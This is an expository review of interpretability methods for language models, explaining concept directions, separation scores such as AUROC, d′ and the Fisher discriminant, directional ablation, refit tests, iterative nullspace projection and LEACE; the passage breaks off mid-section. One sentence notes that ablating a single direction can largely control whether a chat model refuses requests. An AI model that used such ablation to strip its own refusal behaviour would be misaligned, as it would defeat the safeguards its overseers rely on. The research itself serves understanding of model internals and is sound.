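# Weakly encoded concepts: does the signal strength of a direction predict whether ablating it works?

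## What is a concept direction, and what does it mean to ablate one?

A concept direction is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal states that researchers take to represent a human concept, such as positive sentiment or honesty. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, use these directions to detect a concept while a model runs and to change how the model handles it. One way to change this is directional ablation, which removes the part of the internal state that lies along the direction so that researchers can see how the model's behavior differs without it. Before ablating a direction, researchers usually measure its signal strength, which is how cleanly it separates texts with the concept from texts without it. This score is easy to compute and often determines which directions researchers ablate, so it matters whether it predicts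 the result.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) ran most experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per activation, and repeated them on larger models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation.

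Transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, build these vectors by addition. Each layer takes in the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + block_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

Here h₀ is the vector for the token itself and block_ℓ is the computation in layer ℓ. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

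Whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a researcher can inspect or edit the vector at any depth. But a later layer can add back what the researcher deleted, so many ablations repeat the deletion at every layer.

### From examples to a direction

To find a direction for sentiment, researchers start with contrastive examples, which here are texts that differ in sentiment and in as little else as possible. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used a template for a very short film review, with one slot for an adjective and one for a verb. They filled the slots with either positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or negative ones ("horrible", "hated").

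The two sets need to be matched carefully, because any other difference between them also ends up in the direction. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write a shared setup and then two stories from it, one showing a concept and one showing its opposite. They did this for 1,036 pairs of concepts, with a thousand stories on each side of a pair. The direction also depends on which opposite is chosen, so contrasting honesty with deception may give a different direction than contrasting honesty with tact.

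The simplest way to turn examples into a direction is the difference of means, which is the average activation of the positive texts at one layer minus the average activation of the negative texts at the same layer. Dividing this difference by its length gives a unit vector, v.

A linear probe finds a direction through training. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which learns a list of weights w and computes the probability that an activation h came from a positive text as 1/(1 + exp(−w·h)). The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The trained weights serve as the direction.

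The methods for finding a concept direction agree closely for sentiment. In the first layer of GPT2-small, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.991 between the difference of means and the probe's weights, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A random direction had a similarity of 0.005 with either.

This agreement isn't guaranteed, though. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the two vectors are different kinds of object. A difference of means is a displacement between two points, while a probe is a rule for computing a number from an activation. Suppose both equal (1, 1), and we then change units so that the first coordinate of every activation doubles. The displacement becomes (2, 1), but the probe must become (0.5, 1) to give the same results as before. The cosine between them drops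 from 1 to 0.8, although only the units have changed.

Both recipes are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The hypothesis has a strong form, which covers every concept a network uses, and a weak form, which covers only some. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples to the strong form, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

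### Removing a component and adding one

Given a unit vector v, the number h·v measures how far an activation h extends along it. Directional ablation subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

A two-dimensional example shows how ablation works. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let h = (2, 1). Then h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the component of h along v is 2v = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from h leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). Since h′·v = 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, h′ has no component along v, and ablating v again would change nothing.

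Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

h′ = h + av

The researcher chooses a. With a = 2, the same activation moves to (3.2, 2.6), and its component along v rises from 2 to 4. With a = −2, it moves to (0.8, −0.6), the same point as under ablation, but only because its component along v happens to be 2. The activation (1, 3) has a component of 3 along v. Ablation removes all 3, while steering with a = −2 removes 2 and leaves 1. Ablation removes whatever component each activation has along v, whereas steering shifts every activation by the same amount.

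The size of the vector therefore matters for steering but not for ablation. Yao and colleagues observe that ablation uses only the line on which a direction lies, so the length and sign of the original vector make no difference. A steering strength is hard to interpret without a scale. Scherbakov and colleagues used strengths between a tenth and a half of the typical length of an activation. At the top of that range, they steered a Llama model along a direction running from helplessness to hardiness while it wrote a post on whether people can change their circumstances. The model wrote about determination and hard work when steered one way, and described people as stuck where they were born when steered the other way.

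Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablating it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, did both for one mode of response in a Llama model. Adding the direction raised the behaviour's rate from 0% to 86%. Ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half, while a random direction of equal length had no effect. The direction was therefore almost enough to produce the behaviour by itself, but a good part of the natural behaviour remained after ablation.

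Ablating a sentiment direction also removes only part of a model's ability. Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly and ablated a sentiment direction at every token and every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than one percent, which is good evidence that the model was using the sentiment direction. However, the direction came from distributed alignment search, which trains a direction on the effect of swapping its value between inputs, rather than from a difference of means or a probe. The result is therefore little evidence about directions that researchers choose for how well they separate examples of a concept from other examples.

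Directional ablation became well known through research on refusal. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request.

Ablating a direction removes only one of an activation's thousands of dimensions, so it may remove less than one expects. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of the same events and took the difference in activation for each pair. The pairs shared a very consistent sentiment direction, but subtracting it from the individual differences left 83% to 91% of their length. By the Pythagorean theorem, removing a direction that accounts for 17% of a vector's squared length leaves √0.83, or about 91%, of its length. Some of the remainder will reflect incidental wording, but the researchers could also use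 it to predict, better than chance, whether a text was formal or casual and what audience it addressed, so whether such an ablation has succeeded depends on its purpose.

### The expectation and the case for testing it

We call a concept weakly encoded when it is poorly separated. This term describes a measurement, which doesn't by itself establish how the model represents the concept. One might expect a clearly separated concept to be easy to remove, and a weakly encoded one to be either absent from the model or present in a form that a linear edit cannot reach.

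There is some reason to expect a direction's signal strength to predict whether ablating it works. Scoring and ablation both use the same quantity, the component h·v. If this component is much the same in texts with and without the concept, ablation seems to have little of the concept to remove. The transformer's architecture also offers some support. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) note that important parts of a transformer, including the final step that scores the next token, read from the residual stream by plain matrix multiplication. They argue that any feature the model passes on this way must occupy the same linear subspace in every context. If so, linear tools look for concepts in roughly the form the model uses.

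Some statements of the linear representation hypothesis cover both reading and editing concepts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) takes linearity to mean that simple probes can read concepts, that moving activations along certain directions can steer outputs, and that activations are sums of such directions. Anyone who accepts all three claims will take success at reading a concept as a sign that editing it will work.

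Scoring directions also takes less compute than testing them. A 32-layer model offers at least 32 candidate directions for each concept, and more if one looks inside the layers. Testing each by intervention means running the edited model and grading its output every time, whereas a score needs only the activations already collected. So researchers score first and intervene afterwards. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) describes the dominant habit in the field as extracting a concept from the single "best layer", the one where a probe or difference of means separates the classes most. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a method for making models more truthful, selects attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, in the same way. It ranks them by probe accuracy and edits only those at the top. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) states the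 habit as a rule, that "spaces being steered should be linearly discriminative with respect to the target concept".

To support the rule, Torop and colleagues cite the earlier finding that steering only the top-ranked heads works better than steering all of them. This is some evidence, but it compares editing a few heads with editing many. Testing the rule requires comparing high-scoring heads with the same number of low-scoring ones.

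There is also reason to doubt that a separation score predicts the effect of an intervention. The score concerns how the input shapes an activation, while the effect depends on what the rest of the network does with that activation. Lee and colleagues treat claims about how a representation forms and claims about how it is used as logically distinct, and complain that the literature often conflates them. Billa trained a probe that classified concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect on the model's predictions. This shows that a high score does not guarantee influence, but because the experiment tested steering, it does not settle the question for ablation.

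A direction can score well and still depend heavily on which stories it was computed from. Scherbakov and colleagues computed directions from only eight stories with a concept and eight without it. Along these directions, a random new story with the concept outscored a random new story without it 81% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. But two directions for the same concept, computed from different sets of stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. By the arithmetic above, ablating one would leave about nine tenths of the other's length. With 128 stories per side, the similarity rose above 0.9. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) make a related point in *Do vision models know that three is three?*: a classifier can separate two classes even when no consistent direction leads from one to the other.

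The expectation about low scores is harder to check because researchers usually ablate only the directions that score well, so they learn almost nothing about what ablating the others would have done. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of models that give way under pressure, is an exception. It ablates directions only if they pass a validation gate, except for one that failed, which it ablates as a negative control. The control is sensible for its purpose, but the study fixes its interpretation in advance. If ablating the rejected direction had changed behaviour, the study would have concluded that the intervention disturbs the model in some generic way. Under that rule, the effect of ablating a weakly encoded direction that the model really does use would be mistaken for a fault in the method.

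## What does a separation score measure, and what does it miss?

Researchers commonly use several separation scores, which can give very different results for the same activations. Whether a direction passes a validation gate or counts as weakly encoded therefore depends on which score they compute.

### Accuracy, AUROC, d′, the Fisher discriminant and S

Most scores reduce each activation to a single number, its component h·v along the direction. They then measure how little the numbers from texts with the concept overlap with the numbers from texts without it.

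Probe accuracy is the simplest separation score. The researcher picks a threshold and measures the share of new examples that fall on the correct side of it. With classes of equal size, guessing gives 50%. But accuracy is 100% whether the two classes barely avoid overlapping or lie far apart.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes it as the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. The 81% to 93% that Scherbakov and colleagues found for directions from eight stories per side was also an AUROC, though they called it something else.

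The discriminability index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the two class means divided by the typical spread within a class:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the means of the projected numbers and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Unlike accuracy, d′ has no ceiling.

If both classes follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same variance, d′ fixes the AUROC. Take one random number from each class and subtract the negative from the positive. Measured in units of the spread, the difference has a mean of d′ and a variance of 2, because the variances of independent numbers add. The positive example wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

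AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian number falls below x. A d′ of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, and a d′ of 3 gives 0.98. The best possible threshold, halfway between the means, gives an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), which is 69% for a d′ of 1 and 93% for a d′ of 3.

These scores all take the direction as given. The Fisher discriminant, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced, is the direction with the largest d′:

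w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The vectors μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two classes. The matrix Σ is the within-class covariance, which describes how much each coordinate varies within a class and which coordinates vary together. If the variation is the same in every direction, w points along the difference of means. Otherwise, w gives less weight to directions with more within-class variation.

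Henry's score, S, needs no projection:

S = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

The trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. The numerator of S is the same gap that d′ uses along the difference of means, but d′ divides it by the spread along that one direction, while S divides it by the spread across all dimensions of the activation.

### The same activations under different scores

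Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 within each class, and the class means are 3 apart. The total within-class variance is 1,000, so S = 3/√1,000 = 0.095, which looks negligible. But along the difference of means, the standard deviation within each class is only 1, so d′ is 3, the AUROC is 0.98, and the classes overlap little.

Suppose the same gap lies on an axis with a variance of 100, and the other variances are smaller so that the total is still 1,000. S is still 0.095, but d′ falls to 3/10 = 0.3 and the AUROC falls to 0.58, not much better than chance (0.5).

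Another coordinate may also share the noisy axis's noise. For example, a second coordinate could have a variance of 100, no connection to the concept, and a correlation of 0.99 with the first, with the total again kept at 1,000. Separation along the difference of means does not improve, but the Fisher direction subtracts 0.99 times the second coordinate from the first, which cancels most of the noise and leaves the gap intact. The variance drops from 100 to about 2, and d′ rises from 0.3 to 2.1.

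| Where the gap of 3 lies | S | d′ along the difference of means | AUROC along the difference of means | AUROC along the Fisher direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An axis of variance 1 | 0.095 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| An axis of variance 100 | 0.095 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| An axis of variance 100 with a correlated neighbour | 0.095 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

Along the difference of means, S equals d′ times the square root of the share of within-class variance that lies along that direction. This share is at most 1, so S can never exceed d′. A high S therefore guarantees decent separation, but when S is low, separation can be good or poor. In GPT2-XL, the highest S Henry found was 1.17, for credibility. For Gaussian classes, this implies an AUROC of at least 0.80. GPT2-XL has 1,600 numbers per activation, so if the within-class variance were the same in every direction, d′ would be about 47.

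Henry concedes that S is "not guaranteed monotone with linear separability", meaning that it need not rise when the classes become easier to separate with a linear rule. This is because the denominator of S contains the total spread, while separability depends on the spread along the direction that distinguishes the classes. The two spreads would rise and fall together if activations varied equally in all directions, but in the residual stream a few "rogue dimensions" account for most of the total. S can therefore fall from one layer to the next because the spread along a rogue dimension has grown, even if the concept is as easy to read as before.

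The Fisher criterion is hard to use here because it requires inverting the covariance matrix, which Henry notes is numerically unreliable in high dimensions without a correction. For example, 250 pairs of texts give 500 activations, but a model like Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and a covariance matrix of that size estimated from 500 points has no inverse.

Having few examples and many dimensions also makes the Fisher direction seem to separate classes better than it does. Braun compared directions on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. In some datasets the classes overlapped heavily along the difference of means but not at all along the Fisher direction. Overfitting could explain this, as could a correlated neighbour like the one in the table. Braun projected the same 1,000 activations used to compute the direction, and in 4,096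 dimensions some linear rule will almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. Measuring how much of the improvement is real would require new examples.

S also depends on the units of each coordinate. Dividing the coordinate with variance 100 by ten leaves d′ at 0.3 but cuts S from 0.095 to 0.01, although the next layer could undo the change with one multiplication. In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that they prove stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. They look for the flat boundary that puts every example of a target class on one side, with as few examples of the other class as possible on that side. The score is 1 minus the ratio of those other-class examples to the number of target-class examples.

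Their measure depends on which class is the target. For example, ten positive and ten negative examples might lie on a line, with nine positives far to the right and the tenth in the middle of the negatives. If the positives are the target, a threshold that keeps all of them also lets in five negatives, for a score of 0.5. If the negatives are the target, a threshold that keeps all of them lets in only one positive, for a score of 0.9. The AUROC is 0.95 either way. One outlier can make a concept look weakly encoded under one measure and strongly encoded under another.

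### Examples, tokens and layers

A separation score depends on the texts as well as the model. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studied 17 concepts with about 250 pairs of texts for each. Language models wrote the pairs, and the negative text in each was supposed to lack the concept. Henry had 31 people check a sample of 180 pairs, and only 66% of those were clean. The pairs were reasonably clean for fourteen concepts, but not for causation, deception and moral valence. For moral valence, none of the ten sampled pairs was clean, because the negatives described morally bad behaviour when they should have been morally neutral.

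No separation score would have caught this, because, as Henry points out, a probe separates pairs of opposites perfectly. The pairs gave a stable direction with a good score, but the direction ran from good to bad. Ablating it would test whether the model needs the difference between good and bad, not whether it recognises that a text raises a moral question. The check covered only about ten pairs per concept, so the ranking of the concepts is rough, but a failure in all ten pairs is unlikely to be due to chance.

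Bad labels can also push a score down. Henry found that about 72% of the original pairs for exfiltration (smuggling data out of a system) had their positive and negative labels swapped. If the swapped pairs are otherwise like the rest, the difference of means shrinks to 0.72 − 0.28 = 44% of its correct length and points backwards. Neither S nor d′ has a sign, so the reversal would not show up in the score, and the concept would look more weakly encoded than it is.

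A separation score also depends on which token the activations are read from. Henry reads every activation at the final token of the text, and lists this as a limitation. Other researchers have found that chat models encode the harmfulness of a request at the last token of the instruction, but encode refusal at the last token of the formatting that follows it. A researcher who reads only one of these positions may well find one concept strongly encoded and the other weakly. Braun computed directions for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, some of which ended with an answer filled in while others stopped before the answer. The cosine similarities between the resulting directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

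Scores also change from layer to layer, and the layer with the best score depends on the examples. In the first version of Henry's paper, S for credibility in GPT2-XL peaked at layer 29 of 48. After Henry rebuilt the dataset with the full 250 pairs, S peaked at layer 45 in the same model. When a concept has a shallow peak and a deep one, the directions at the two peaks differ, with average cosines between 0.12 and 0.41 depending on the concept. Comparing S across layers therefore often means comparing different directions. S may also peak at a layer because differences in wording between the two sets of texts are strongest there.

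### What the probe learns by itself

A trained probe can memorise its labels, unlike a difference of means, which has nothing to tune. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that predates most of today's transformers, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. Because these labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

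A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Hewitt and Liang raised the network's selectivity to 16.6 points, with almost no loss of accuracy, by cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. The linear probe's 71.2% on the random labels shows that even linear probes memorise a good deal.

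Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one ranks highest. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, and that this helps a probe memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike language because they fix one label per word, while a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels and so looked like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper explains that the control task is not purely a test of the probe. Activations contain the word's identity,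 which is all that the random labels depend on.

This objection seems right. It would be safer to conclude from high selectivity only that the probe found something beyond the particular shortcut that the control task tests for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes further and takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

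Researchers now design control tasks around the shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, and their AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

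Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, took another approach and measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine a sender who has both the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a first small block of t₁ labels without any help, at log₂K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

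L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here pᵢ is the probability the probe assigns after training on the first i blocks. If the activations have clear structure, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total, L, is small. A second method encodes the probe's weights along with its errors, so a complicated probe needs a longer code. The two methods gave similar results.

On the parts-of-speech task, Voita and Titov's probe was 97.5% accurate on the real labels and 91.9% accurate on random ones in one ELMo layer. Under the method that sends the weights, the real labels took 85 kilobits and the random ones took 470. In the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but these still took more kilobits, at 267 against 163. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, still uses the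 measure. For a weakly encoded concept, the measure would help show whether a probe is failing because it has too few examples or because there is little to find.

### Significant and large scores

A significance test measures how unlikely a score would be if the concept made no difference to the activations. As Braun notes, a p-value does not measure the size of an effect. With n independent examples in each class, the gap between the means lies about d′√(n/2) standard errors from zero, so any nonzero d′ becomes significant with enough data.

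A gate that requires only statistical significance can accept a nearly useless direction and reject a better one, because significance depends on sample size as well as separation. With a d′ of 0.1 and 10,000 examples per class, the gap is 7.1 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance about once in a trillion tries. But the AUROC is only 0.53, so the direction barely helps tell one text from another. With a d′ of 1 and five examples per class, the AUROC is 0.76, but the gap is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of about 2.

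Examples are often not independent, which makes p-values even smaller. Henry reports that more abstract concepts become separable over a wider range of layers, with a rank correlation of 0.307 and a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁸. Abstractness therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in rank (0.307 squared). Because the 765 measurements share models and concepts, Henry tells readers to rely on the size of the correlation rather than the p-value.

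Across the 36 datasets, Braun found no significant correlation between d′ along the difference of means and d′ along the Fisher direction. The two scores could still be moderately related, because a correlation across only 36 datasets has to reach about 0.33 to be significant.

### What later layers do with the direction

Every score in this section takes the same two inputs, which are activations and labels. The effect of an ablation also depends on the rest of the network. Let f(h) be some output of the model, such as its score for the next token being "yes", computed from the activation h by the later layers. For a small change, ablating v alters this output by approximately

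f(h′) − f(h) ≈ −(h·v) × (∇f(h)·v)

Separation scores summarise one factor, the component h·v. The other factor, ∇f(h)·v, is the downstream sensitivity, or how fast the output changes as the activation moves along v. None of the formulas for accuracy, AUROC, d′, the Fisher discriminant or S includes it. If two networks had identical weights up to a given layer and different weights after it, every score at that layer would be the same for both, but ablating the direction could change one network's answers and leave the other's unchanged.

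## When has an ablation succeeded?

Researchers use four different results as evidence that an ablation succeeded: (1) the probe that supplied the direction stops working, (2) no new linear probe can detect the concept in the ablated activations, (3) the two classes move closer together at the model's last layer, or (4) the model's behavior changes. The second result implies the first, because the original probe is one of the linear probes that training could have found. Otherwise, any of the four can occur without the others.

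The old probe reads only the component along v. Ablation removes that component, so the probe gives every text the same score. This would happen in any network, whether or not the network used the concept.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the problem with two coordinates. Let a label y be +1 or −1, and suppose the network stores it twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that uses only the first coordinate has the direction v = (1, 0), and ablating v leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without error. The model can no longer do the task if its later layers use the first coordinate, but its output stays the same if they use the second. Ablating the second coordinate instead would leave the old probe working, even though a model that relied on that coordinate would fail.

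In the same example, the class means start 2.83 apart, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and end 2 apart, a fall of 29%. If the activation had thousands of other varying dimensions, its total spread would barely change, so S would also fall by about 29% while y stayed perfectly readable. Henry counts an ablation as effective when it reduces separation, with a threshold of 20 percentage points, and describes the causal support for ablating at separation peaks as "geometric, not yet behavioral". Even losing all separation at the last layer may not change the output, because the final scoring step may give no weight to the coordinate that held the concept.

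### The refit test

The refit test trains a new probe on the ablated activations. Jiang applied it to small networks on three tasks where the right answer is known at every token. In the parity task, the network tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. In permutation composition, it tracks which of six possible orders three objects are in after a series of swaps and rotations. In the bracket task, it tracks how many brackets are still open, up to ten. For each task, Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network with 128 numbers per activation: a transformer, two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and two newer models (Mamba and Mamba-2) that also carry a running state from token to token. Jiang trained each combination four times, for a total of 60 networks.

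Ablating the old probe's direction hardly ever hindered a new probe, which came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. In the first layer of the bracket transformer, accuracy was 1.000 before the ablation and 1.000 after refitting. In the last layer of the parity Mamba, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Jiang also removed all the directions that a multiclass probe uses, and a refitted probe still recovered accuracy.

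The drop in task accuracy varied more. On bracket depth, ablating one direction reduced accuracy by close to a third. On parity and permutations the drop was between 0 and 4.9%, but an appendix lists drops of 19% and 32% for two kinds of parity network, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Jiang rejects the usual conclusion, that the networks need their representation of depth and can do without the other two, because the label was still available to the network after every one of these ablations. The large drops show that a network was fragile to the loss of one coordinate, but not how it would perform without the label.

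Ablating a direction can also leave accuracy almost unchanged because the activations barely vary along it. Before training a probe, researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. To apply the trained weights to the raw activations, they must divide each weight by the same number. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 then gets 100 times the weight of an equally informative one with a standard deviation of 1, and ablating the resulting direction changes the activations very little. In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance on average than a random direction. Ablating it lowered task accuracy by 0.02%, which doesn't show whether the model uses parity. Jiang disregards single-direction results unless the direction carries at least three times the variance of a random one.

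### Removing directions until no probe works

If a new probe can still detect the concept after an ablation, a researcher can ablate that probe's direction too, and repeat. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a method called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier and removes the direction of the classifier's weight vector from every activation. The resulting activations lie in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that it scores as zero. A second classifier, trained on them, gives the next direction to remove, which is at right angles to the first. The process stops when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

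Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on vectors for words with a strong male or female association. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy at first and 49.3% after 35 rounds. But a small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still reached 85.0%, so the method had removed only the information that a linear classifier can use.

Jiang used iterative nullspace projection inside the running networks and measured the loss in task accuracy, a pairing that researchers call amnesic probing. The loss is relative:

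loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A loss of 1 means the network does no better than guessing. Removing many dimensions does damage regardless of what they contain, so Jiang also removed random subspaces of the same size for comparison. Jiang removed at most 100 directions in the small networks and at most 256 in two pretrained models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, which both have 768 numbers per activation.

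| Task and model | Directions removed (average) | New probe's accuracy afterwards | Chance | Loss from erasure | Loss from random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.50 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Permutations, small transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.17 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Bracket depth, small transformer | 100 | 0.314 | 0.09 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.538 | 0.50 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
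| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.635 | 0.50 | 0.886 | 0.013 |
| Bracket depth, Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.420 | 0.09 | 0.918 | 0.418 |

This reverses the earlier result for parity. The two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, while ablating random subspaces of equal size reduced it by less than 0.03. The Mamba model is the one that lost 0.02% when Jiang ablated a single direction. The comparison is weaker for bracket depth because a random 100-dimensional subspace covers most of a 128-dimensional layer. The contrast is clear again in the small transformer at 32 directions, where the loss was 0.83, compared with 0.04 for a random subspace.

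The procedure reached chance in only 4 of the 16 pretrained cases before the limit, so some of the label was still readable in most of them. The losses also varied a lot across the four training runs for each combination, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

Jiang also repeated the single-direction ablation at every layer. For bracket depth in Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at the last layer (98.8%), where ablation reduced accuracy by 19% in relative terms, but the largest reduction, 30%, came four layers earlier. In Mamba-130M, the probe was also most accurate at the last layer (99.0%), where ablation reduced accuracy by only 0.7%, compared with 46% four layers earlier. Choosing the layer with the most accurate probe would have missed the most damaging ablation in both models.

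### When one direction is enough

For a binary label, ablating one direction can remove everything that a linear probe trained to minimise its average error could use, but that direction is usually not the probe's weight vector. Having to remove 96 directions to erase the label therefore doesn't mean that the network stores it in 96 places.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on linear erasure, gives an example in which ablating a probe's direction removes less information than ablating the difference of means. Let a and y be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let h = (a, a + y). A probe with weights (−1, 1) recovers y exactly by subtracting the first coordinate from the second. Ablating that direction leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to 2a + y. This equals 3 or −1 when y is +1, and 1 or −3 when y is −1, so a new probe with a threshold of 2 is right 75% of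 the time. The difference of means is (0, 2). Ablating it removes the second coordinate and leaves only a, which carries no information about y.

The general argument uses covariance. Here, let Σ be the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes pooled. Two linear scores u·h and w·h have the covariance

Cov(u·h, w·h) = uᵀΣw

If we ablate the direction Σw instead of w, any score that a new linear probe computes from the ablated activations is uncorrelated with the old score. The new score equals u·h for some u at right angles to Σw, so its covariance with the old score, uᵀΣw, is 0. In the example, Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so Σw = (0, 1), the same direction as the difference of means. Σw always points along the difference of means when the label is binary and the probe is fitted by least squares.

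Ablating w works only if Σw and w are parallel, as they are when activations vary equally in every direction. In Jiang's example of h = (y, y), the probe's direction is (1, 0) but the difference of means is (2, 2), and ablating the difference of means removes both copies of y. If the activations are jointly Gaussian and the concept depends only on w·h, ablating Σw also removes nonlinear information about the concept, because uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, so this is an idealisation.

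*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared removing the difference of means with removing a classifier's direction, using the same word vectors as Ravfogel and colleagues. Removing the difference of means achieved in one step what took iterative nullspace projection 10 to 15 rounds. The iterative method used a support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the gap between the classes. Its weights depend mainly on the points nearest the boundary, so removing its direction can leave most of the points in the two classes far apart.

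*LEACE* proves the matching theorem that no linear probe can beat a constant guess on any of the usual (convex) measures of loss if and only if all the class means are equal. Equal means are sufficient because a probe's average convex loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. When the means are equal, the probe can therefore do no better than give every example the score of the shared mean.

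Equal means do not guarantee chance accuracy, though. Suppose three positive examples score 1 and a fourth scores −3, while four negative examples score 0. Both means are 0, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies seven of eight examples correctly, and the AUROC is 0.75. Haghighatkhah and colleagues note that outliers can make mean projection fail in this way, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. Whether a refit test counts as passed can therefore depend on which metric is used.

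The LEACE method, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the means with the smallest possible edit:

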